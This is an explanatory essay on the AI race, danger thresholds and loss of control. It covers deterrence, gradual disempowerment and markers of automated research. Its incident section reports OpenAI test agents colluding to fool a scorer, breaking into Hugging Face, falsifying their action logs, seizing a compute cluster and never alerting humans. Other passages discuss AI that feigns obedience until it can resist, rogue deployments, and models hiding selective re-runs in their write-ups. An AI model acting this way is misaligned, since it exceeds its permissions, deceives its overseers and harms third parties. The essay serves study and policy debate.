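# Racing to the edge of perceived controllability in AI development

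## The problem of a danger threshold nobody can locate

A government that develops artificial intelligence (AI), or hosts the companies developing it, has to decide how far the technology should advance. More capable systems bring faster economic growth, better weapons and better intelligence gathering, all of which increase a state's power over its rivals. But there may be a level of capability at which people lose control of the technology, with consequences for every country. A government risks ruining itself and its rivals if it halts too late, but halting early gives those rivals an advantage.

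On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that AI development could be approaching a point where it involves little or no human work. The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, called this a tipping point, because AI could then improve itself in ways that nobody could guarantee to control. This process, in which AI systems do all or nearly all of the research that produces more capable AI systems, is usually called recursive self-improvement.

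A government can easily conclude that everything short of the tipping point is safe, although Burnham did not claim this and also pointed to a recent attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry that AI tools seemed to have made possible. For a government that believes it, the attractive policy is racing to the edge, which means getting ahead of rivals by advancing as close to the supposed danger threshold as possible and stopping there.

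### The main terms

An AI system's capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks it can complete. Two levels come up throughout the literature. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be far more capable than that. Speaking of "levels" is a simplification, because capability has no agreed unit and is hard to assess. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong.

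Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system that acts against their wishes. An AI agent that deletes a company's files before an engineer shuts it down does not qualify. Some writers use the term more broadly. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes three degrees, and the mildest, "deviation", covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but less economic damage than the threshold US agencies use for a national-level event. Governments can survive deviations and learn from them. The decision about how far to advance depends on the severe cases, where the people in charge have no effective way to intervene.

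The danger threshold is the level of AI capability above which loss of control becomes likely. There may be no such level, since control might instead weaken gradually as systems improve.

Shared-fate deterrence is restraint based on each state's belief that if anyone lost control of an AI, all of them would be ruined. A government deterred in this way holds back for its own sake and expects its rivals to do the same.

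### Why a threshold changes the decision

Some officials who fear advanced AI think that every advance carries some danger, while others think that danger begins only above a threshold. Which view they hold affects how far they will go. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a government is considering ten further steps in capability, each worth 1 unit of advantage over a rival, and that losing control would do it 100 units of harm.

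One official might put the chance of losing control at 2 per cent for each step. The expected loss from a step is then 2 units against a gain of 1, so this official advises stopping at once. A second official, who believes in a threshold, might be sure that the first seven steps are harmless and the eighth is fatal. This official advises taking seven steps, for a gain of 7 units at no risk, and then stopping. The second official therefore advises going much further, despite believing that taking all ten steps would mean certain ruin, while the first puts the danger of all ten at about 18 per cent. If the sixth step is actually the fatal one, a government following the second official's advice will take it believing that the seventh is safe too.

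The belief that danger starts at a threshold also changes how restraint works between states. Fear of a shared catastrophe can restrain them only at that threshold, late in a race, when both sides have spent heavily and neither wants to come second. If every step carried danger, that fear would influence each decision from the start, and even a modest slowdown would add some safety.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting although both would prefer that neither did. A state scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. (Only the order of the scores matters.) Racing scores higher whatever the rival does, so both states race and each gets 2, when each would have got 3 if neither had raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum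 reject this picture, partly because they think its supporters understate the catastrophic risks of racing, which threaten even the likely winner.

A government that believes in a danger threshold doesn't count loss of control as a risk of any step below it, which restores much of the case for racing up to that point. Preventive war, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also count among the dangers, remains a risk below the threshold, since a rival might attack to stop an AI project that its owners still had fully under control.

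### Two fears about a rival, and the threat of sabotage

A government watching a rival's AI programme has two things to fear. The rival may build a superintelligent system, keep control of it and use it to dominate everyone else, or it may lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, including the rival. Both fears are part of the argument in "Superintelligence Strategy", which Dan Hendrycks published with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in March 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend that argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

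*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses the fear of a rival that keeps control of its AI in terms of a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and to stay in that position indefinitely. Foreign governments may worry that the holder would use this advantage to destroy their country's ability to survive. Whether AI could confer such an advantage remains deeply uncertain, but the worry can drive policy long before that is settled. Promises do little to ease it. In Hendrycks and Khoja's example, Russia would not be reassured by American promises that a superintelligence would serve only peaceful ends.

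Rendall and colleagues stress that no earlier arms race involved the fear that a rival would lose control of what it was building. That prospect gives even the rival's allies cause for alarm, and a loss of control would leave nobody to bargain with afterwards. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that deterrence requires an adversary who perceives threats, weighs consequences and changes course to avoid punishment, and that an uncontrolled AI is unlikely to work that way. Any pressure therefore has to be directed at the government building the system, before it loses control.

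The two fears justify different policies. A government that mainly fears a competent rival has reason to go faster. If it mainly fears a careless rival, going faster makes things worse, because its haste encourages the rival to hurry too. Whether to share safety research also depends on which fear is stronger. A method for keeping AI under control makes an accident abroad less likely, but it also makes the rival more likely to end up with a superintelligence that obeys.

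The case for racing depends on whether a state would gain dominance before or after crossing the danger threshold. If it could gain a decisive advantage from a system it still controls, it would have a reason to race close to the threshold. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the advantage and the danger would arrive together, because superintelligence would be decisive only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which is also when the risk of losing control is greatest. States would then face a trust problem, in which each is better off holding back provided the other does. This is a good argument against rushing to superintelligence, but it has less force against a government that wants a modest, lasting lead and thinks it can stop in time.

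Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's own answer is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could still destroy the other after absorbing a first strike. Sabotage might mean a cyberattack on data centres, a blockade of chip supplies or, at the extreme, a physical strike. Hendrycks and Khoja think these threats are credible because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and too hot to hide easily underground. The sabotage would come before the rival's project succeeded, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Supporters of MAIM would add escalating responses, talks about what would provoke them, and inspections. Critics dispute whether it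 has red lines (limits whose crossing is meant to trigger a threatened response) clear enough to work.

Under shared-fate deterrence, a state holds back because its own project might ruin it, whether or not a rival is able or willing to attack. Nobody has to detect a violation in time or decide to bomb a data centre. But this deterrence depends on what a state believes about the risk, so it does not deter a government that is confident it can control its system. It also does not protect anyone from a rival who succeeds, a danger that MAIM does address.

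The comparison with nuclear weapons is also less reassuring than it first looks. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic model of the race to AGI, observes that a nuclear state with a credible threat to strike back keeps the peace by waiting. The AGI race has no second strike, and a state that waits does nothing to reduce the chance of catastrophe if its rival carries on. In one case modelled in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), both states accept that a mutual race will probably end in ruin but race anyway, because each fears the other's head start more.

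### What makes the threshold hard to plan around

A government that plans on a danger threshold faces three problems: it is drawn towards the threshold, it does not know where the threshold lies, and it disagrees with its rivals about it.

States are drawn toward the threshold because they believe every step below it is safe. Each step brings some advantage, and a state that declines to take it falls behind those that do. This holds even for governments that fear losing control and don't want to dominate anyone. They may intend to stop well short of the threshold, but as long as they think the next step is harmless, they have the same reason to take it as they had to take the last one.

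The calculation above assumed that one official was certain about the eighth step, but no real official has that certainty. Threshold uncertainty means not knowing where the danger threshold lies, as distinct from not knowing how bad crossing it would be. A government can be sure that loss of control would be a catastrophe and have no idea whether it is one step away or ten. If the fatal step is equally likely to be any of the ten, the next step carries a 10 per cent chance of ruin, which is an expected loss of 10 units for a gain of 1, and no step is free of risk. Misplaced confidence about where the threshold lies makes racing to the edge attractive.

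There is little basis for such confidence. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, finds "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Crossing the threshold also might not be obvious at the time. *towards mutually assured cooperation* says that people will probably recognise a related threshold, the moment when AI becomes militarily or economically decisive, only in hindsight.

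Disagreement would remain a problem even if every government took the danger seriously. Suppose that one state places the threshold just above current systems and another places it much higher. The more worried state stops. Its rival believes it can safely continue and sees a chance to gain on a competitor that has stopped, so it goes on until it nears its own estimate. How far the world advances then depends on the most confident government, which may be wrong however confident it is. Agreement on principles does not remove the problem. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Chinese president Xi Jinping wants the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, and Burnham's core principle is almost word for word the same. Two governments can sincerely hold this principle and still differ widely on which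 systems would violate it.

### The position in late 2026

AI is advancing much faster than governments expected, and more people are publicly calling for it to slow down. Before Xi and Trump met in September, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) noted that worry about catastrophe had put AI at the top of their agenda. The two countries have since agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They have also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither agreement limits how capable a system either country may build. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still describes an American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

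## Deciding whether control is lost at a threshold or by degrees

A limit on AI capability makes most sense if danger begins at a particular level. Some writers on AI risk expect people to lose control suddenly once systems pass such a threshold. Others expect a gradual loss over years. Still others think there is a threshold, but that it moves depending on how good the safeguards are. Each view should be able to explain what happened in July 2026, when some of OpenAI's agents escaped their controls for several days.

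### The case for a sharp threshold

The argument usually starts with recursive self-improvement, where each improvement makes AI systems better at research and so leads to more improvements. How far this goes depends on how much further improvement each gain produces. Suppose every unit of improvement lets the system find another half unit. The gains shrink each round (1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on) and add up to 2 units. If each unit leads to 0.9 more, the total is 10. If it leads to 1 or more, the gains never shrink, and only outside limits such as the supply of chips can end the process. A slight change in how good AI is at research could therefore make a very large difference to how capable it becomes.

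Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this process has begun and has drastically sped up progress since about the summer. He fears that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. But a system could become much more capable and remain obedient, so anyone arguing for a threshold needs to explain why obedience would fail.

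In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities start to work well far outside the situations in its training but its alignment, meaning its pursuit of the goals people intend, does not carry over. He expects this because many different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate reasoning and planning, whereas nothing comparable steers a system's goals towards what people want. Planning well helps with almost any goal, and so does avoiding being switched off. Training that made a weaker system accept shutdown could therefore start to fail just as the system became better at avoiding it.

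Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection gave human ancestors appetites for food and sex because those appetites helped them pass on their genes. When their descendants became clever enough to understand this, they kept the appetites but invented contraception. Human abilities also pulled abruptly ahead of those of other animals, even though humans could not redesign their own minds. Soares therefore sees recursive self-improvement as only one way to reach the turn.

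The last step concerns systems that behave well for strategic reasons. An AI with goals of its own, whatever they were, would gain nothing by resisting while its operators could easily shut it down or retrain it, so it would do better to cooperate until resistance was likely to succeed. Joe Carlsmith makes a related point about people in an essay on routes to solving the alignment problem. He argues that we live comfortably alongside one another largely because individuals lack the option of seizing power, and that history doesn't show people routinely refusing that option when they have it. This step could produce a threshold even if capability grew smoothly, because the AI's chance of resisting successfully might rise gradually while its behaviour changed all at once when that chance became good enough.

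If control is lost at a threshold, test results will reassure people until shortly before they reach it. Soares imagines a developer whose systems follow instructions, accept shutdown in games and answer moral questions correctly, and who concludes that alignment was easy. The argument is hard to refute because good test results are consistent with it, and Soares admits that sceptics will probably stay sceptical until it is too late.

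The argument's main weakness is its heavy reliance on one analogy. Critics reply that natural selection was a crude process, or that culture rather than raw intelligence gave humans their advantage. Developers can also anticipate problems and change their methods, which natural selection could not do. In a discussion of *Sharp left turn discourse*, a review of this debate, one commenter expects capability to grow smoothly enough for developers to learn from each generation and correct the next. That optimism depends on people staying in the research process. The commenter thinks recursive self-improvement could undermine the argument, especially with no human involved, and would like to see it banned.

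### The case for gradual loss

People could also lose control without any machine rebelling. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people tolerably well because they depend on them. In the United States, payment for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. People also steer institutions deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting, but much of that influence comes from this same dependence.

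AI could remove the need for people to make decisions and do the work. A firm that has people check every decision will lose business to one that lets AI decide faster and more cheaply, and officials face similar pressure to delegate. As AI takes over the work, households lose income and therefore influence as customers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of the proceeds on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to protect their interests through politics just when they need to. The early stages might look like prosperity. Kulveit and colleagues describe people who grow richer while their say in the economy shrinks, and in the worst case people who can no longer afford land, energy or food.

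This scenario is broader than a system acting against people's wishes, because every AI in it might be doing what its owner asked. It becomes loss of control once nobody can stop the systems without also stopping the economy. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems better would not be enough, and they know of no concrete, plausible plan that would prevent this outcome.

Control could be lost suddenly even while it is being lost by degrees. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If capability keeps rising for as long as gradual disempowerment takes, it will also pass any sharp threshold, and sudden loss of control might come first. A slow decline can also end abruptly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes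 small disruptions that wear down a society's resilience until one critical event causes a catastrophe. A country that had handed its power grid, banks and hospitals to AI one at a time might lose all of them in a failure it could once have withstood.

Control can also fail in one place while it holds in another. In February and March 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. It asked whether agents could set up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. According to a Meetup announcement of a talk by METR's Thomas Broadley, the agents could plausibly have started a small one but could not have hidden it indefinitely.

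*The Loss of Control Playbook* attributes such differences to where people use an AI, what they permit it to do and which tools it can reach. As businesses and governments use AI in more settings and give it more permissions and tools, the *Playbook* predicts that society will reach a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. From then on, safety depends on preventing any such trigger indefinitely.

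How a government defines loss of control affects which failures it notices. The *Playbook* compares the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, under which loss of control can be reversible, with the International AI Safety Report, which uses the term only for cases with no clear way back. A government that adopts the stricter definition will record no losses of control until there is no clear way back from one, and may learn little from the smaller failures before it.

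### A threshold that moves

Carlsmith separates two quantities that people conflate when they talk about a fixed threshold. A developer's "capability frontier" is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed, and its "safety range" extends to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The danger threshold is the top of the safety range. Better methods of shaping an AI's motives, tighter restrictions on what the AI can do, and stronger defences in the outside world all raise this threshold. Carlsmith counts an AI's access to tools and resources as part of its power, so a developer can bring a system closer to the threshold just by giving it more access.

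As an invented example, suppose a developer's systems are at capability level 50 and its safeguards would work up to level 60. If capability rises by 5 levels a year and the safeguards improve by 3, the gap of 10 closes in five years. If AI starts doing the research and capability rises by 10 levels a year instead, the gap closes in under a year and a half. The developer could also keep the gap from ever closing by slowing capability growth to 3 levels a year.

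Carlsmith compares the task to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime give off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime safely and a weak torch to find it with, and they can always stand still. The lamp represents safety research, the torch represents the ability to assess risk, and standing still represents restraint. Even strong safety research is little help to developers who can't see the risks or won't wait for the research to address them.

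Amodei reasons similarly when proposing to slow capability development so that risk prevention can keep up. He adds that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling models that could. If so, safeguards cannot be developed far ahead of capability, and a pause is most useful when systems are already quite advanced, which is a reason to continue development for some time before stopping. Amodei heads a company that sells these systems, but that doesn't affect the logic of the argument.

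The moving-threshold view only partly competes with the other two, because it identifies what the danger depends on but leaves open how steeply risk rises once capability outgrows the safeguards. Carlsmith presents it as a toy model, since real capability has many dimensions and safety is a matter of degree. It is also vulnerable to Soares's argument. If alignment fails when abilities leap, the top of the safety range will drop just as the capability frontier jumps, and a gap that looked comfortable will vanish. Governments face a further complication because each developer has its own safety range, so a level of capability that one laboratory can handle may be too much for another.

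### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

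OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public one. Many of the exercises were impossible to solve in the required way, and agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but from 8 July roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that one agent had improvised.

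The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answer to any exercise, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained it. The scorer didn't check this, so they could have handed the answers in. Because they expected a check, hundreds of agents joined projects to fool the scorer, and some sacrificed their own chances in the test to gather information for the rest. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, mainly as a search for clues about the scorer. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand.

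Agents often noted that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part, but such doubts rarely changed what an agent did. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried. Agents falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot, and the aim was to deceive the scorer. Signs that agents intended to deceive people were rare and weak.

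Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR suspects that an outside process killed them but does not know which one. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. Its analysis covered more than 17,000 recorded events.

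According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents kept operating in the company's own research network until 19 July, when they gained full control of a computing cluster and a security alert led staff to investigate. OpenAI linked this activity to the Hugging Face incident the next day, announced it on 21 July and locked the research model away. It could have acted much earlier. Agents had been leaving one another messages since 12 May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this later that month. In early July agents caused an outage, and the repairs happened to wipe their message board. OpenAI restarted the tests, and within days the agents had built a new one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

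This was a partial loss of control from which people recovered. OpenAI probably had the power to stop the agents throughout, at least until they reached its own cluster, but the people who could have stopped them did not know what was happening.

### What each view makes of it

The incident fits most easily with the idea that control fails by degrees. Control failed in one company's tests after two months of smaller failures, while OpenAI's public products kept working normally. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* compares the events with a list of warning indicators for loss of control and finds several present, including the unauthorised acquisition of resources. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which society stops needing people, played little part. The closest example was the investigation itself, in which investigators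 had to rely on AI agents to read over a thousand enormous transcripts. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation.

The evidence is awkward for people who believe in a sharp threshold, because an AI that behaves well until it can win would not have spent two months leaving messages where staff could find them. They can answer that these agents were trying to pass a test and barely tried to hide from people. Ajeya Cotra, who was one of METR's investigators, gives this answer in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Cotra's personal view is that the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Cotra expects that by early 2027 agents will probably be able to set up a lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company, which could then recruit newer models and corrupt the monitoring. Later groups may also hide better,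 so this might be the last clear warning.

Amodei thinks that equally misaligned but more capable agents could have done catastrophic damage, and that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents might take over much of the internet. These informed guesses are good reasons for alarm, but they are weak evidence that control is lost at a threshold, since Amodei describes damage that keeps growing as capability grows.

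OpenAI's findings suggest that control is lost at a threshold, and that the threshold depends on safeguards. The company ran these tests without the protections it applies to its public products. When it later ran a similar test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Models with the same level of capability could therefore be manageable in one setting and out of control in another. These estimates should be treated with some caution, because OpenAI made them afterwards, when it knew what to look for, and they point to a problem that it can fix by adding safeguards.

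The damage also depends on other people's defences, which a developer does not control. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* points out that a more critical target with weaker security might have suffered far more, and that nobody knows what such a group would do to a bank or a hospital.

### How the answer changes the decision

On a graph of the chance of losing control against capability, a sharp threshold would appear as a line that stays almost flat and then rises steeply. For example, the chance might stay below 0.1 per cent up to capability level 7 and reach 90 per cent at level 8. A government at level 7 would then have an overwhelming reason to stop but no warning, because everything it had seen would look the same if the threshold were at level 12.

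If control is lost by degrees, the chance of losing it rises from the start, and the rise gradually steepens. The chance might be 1 per cent at the first level, then 2, 4, 7, 11 and 16. This government does get warnings, because accidents become more frequent and more serious as it advances. But it has no obvious place to stop, so it has to decide for itself how much risk is tolerable. If it has already accepted going from 7 to 11 per cent, the same argument will support going to 16.

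When the threshold moves, either line shifts right as safeguards improve and left as they weaken or as people give AI more access. A country could then lose control without building more capable AI, by connecting its existing systems to more of its infrastructure. A limit fixed at one level of capability might become too strict or too lax. Officials would need to check whether each new system's safeguards work at its level of capability and in the setting where people will use it.

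A government that doesn't know which picture is right should treat an incident like July's as a reason for concern, because it is one under any of them. A year without such an incident is reassuring only if risk rises gradually and somebody is looking for signs of trouble. In June 2026 the agents were already exchanging messages and had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems, yet the leaders who handled the outage a week later did not know that the message board existed.

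## Estimating where the threshold lies

Nobody can observe the danger threshold directly. A government can only track a marker that rises with capability and guess the level at which people would start to lose control. The four most common markers are the computing power used to train a system, the length of the tasks it completes unaided, the share of AI research that AI does, and the ability to act outside permitted bounds. Danger could arrive while any of these still looked low.

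### What the markers measure and miss

Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Developers must plan and pay for it in advance, so officials can know it before the model exists. But better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) accounts for this with "effective compute", meaning how many times more compute a team would have needed to match the newer model using the older model's algorithms. If a developer doubles its compute and also finds algorithms that need half as much for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold, but an official who counts raw compute sees only a doubling. If algorithms halved the compute needed every year, then after five years a fixed limit on raw compute would allow models that once took 32 times as much.

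Developers also draw new abilities out of a model after its main training. OpenAI built the reasoning models o1, o3 and o4-mini on GPT-4o. According to The Decoder, these models tackle complex tasks by doing more computation while they work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who estimates that AI companies run their own models with roughly 10,000 times more compute than the public does. The same model can therefore do much more inside the company that built it than outside, with no change in its training compute.

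In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR introduced task length as a way to compare AI with people. It timed experts on a set of tasks, then used those times to work out the length of task a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. By this measure, Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 about 90 minutes a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 12 hours a year after that. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the doubling time for task length at roughly four months, down from seven.

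The result depends heavily on the success rate required. At a stricter rate, the figure for Opus 4.6 drops from about 12 hours to 1 hour 10 minutes, according to Wikipedia's article *METR*. It isn't obvious which figure matters for danger, because an AI running a laboratory would have to be reliable, while one trying to escape might fail many times and need to succeed only once.

Task length has other weaknesses. The tasks come from software engineering, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* covers the complaint that they are unrealistic. The measure also works worst on the most capable systems. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview managed "at least" 16 hours, close to the limit of what its tasks can measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated some of the model's behaviour. By November, Kinniment, Shetty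 and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

The share of AI research that AI does matters because of recursive self-improvement, but research speed doesn't rise in proportion to that share. Suppose AI does its part of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace. If AI does half the work, research goes twice as fast. At 90 per cent it goes ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole. In practice experiments take time and chips, so the real gains would be much smaller. But a rise from 80 to 90 per cent would only double the maximum possible speed, while a rise from 90 to 99 per cent would multiply it by ten. A government that expected each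 percentage point to matter equally would badly underestimate the effect of the last few.

The ability to act outside permitted bounds comes closest to loss of control. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR judged agents able to start a small rogue deployment and thought they plausibly had a motive to do so. Like the threshold, this marker changes with safeguards and access. Testers also see only the abilities they elicit, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

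Governments that rely on public information get all these readings late, because companies keep their strongest models to themselves for a time. Data on Anthropic's internal models rule out the view that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at the company's public models could argue for that view.

### How much AI research AI already does

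Measurements of automated research in 2026 seem to contradict one another. Anthropic's are the most impressive. As of May, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase. In the second quarter, a typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by Claude itself, rose 50 percentage points in six months to 76 per cent.

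The results are strongest where a person has already set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic also asked its agents to work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between a poor result and an ideal one. The agents closed 97 per cent and designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

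Claude is less good at deciding what to do next. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour and asked its models what they would have done. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time.

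OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives more modest figures. It estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. The 46 per cent figure covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so it is not the share of OpenAI's research that AI does.

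Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether AI could invent a new way of improving a model after its main training. It gave 3,000 hours of processor time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). Epoch compared their results with a human-devised method from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, or 15 per cent after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, effectively nothing, according to the full report (Owen, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026).

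Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until a run scored better by chance. Sol left this out of its write-up and Fable 5 mentioned it only in passing, so a person would have to check everything the models produced. Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training did better but still fell short of the paper's result.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to invent a training method, but The Decoder reported that it had already trained a smaller model by itself from a fairly vague prompt. AI is much better at carrying out research than at originating it, and the companies mostly measured the former. The more progress depends on new ideas, the more this gap matters. Anthropic argues that major ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up research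 enormously while people still supplied the ideas. Epoch tested only one invention, so its result is weak evidence about whether AI could come up with others.

METR instead tried to measure the overall effect by studying research at Anthropic for 11 weeks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

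Researchers must work much more than twice as fast to double the growth rate of effective compute, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so their growth rates add. Suppose each normally contributes 1 unit of growth a year, for a total of 2. If training compute still contributes 1, algorithms must contribute 3 to bring the total to 4. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, output rises with the square root of the work, so tripling output takes nine times as much work. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times, which becomes about 10 after allowing for each new improvement being harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

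This model is very simple, its inputs are uncertain, and self-reports of productivity are often too high. But if the acceleration is real and keeps compounding, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

The same evidence is relevant to a threshold Anthropic set for itself. Its safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in an investor filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

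The dispute had started in May, when METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's previous assessment for relying on a staff survey that provided little evidence, and for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it. Even a company with complete access to its own data can pass or come close to a marker without anyone being sure.

### Who expects danger, and at what level

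Some researchers want development to stop well before superintelligence because nobody knows how to make such a system safe. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants AI research paused as soon as possible and an international slowdown lasting many years. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he doubts that developers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even if AI helps with the safety research. The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, which the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for building it, as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* recounts. In polling, 64 per cent of Americans agreed that superintelligence should not be built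 until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

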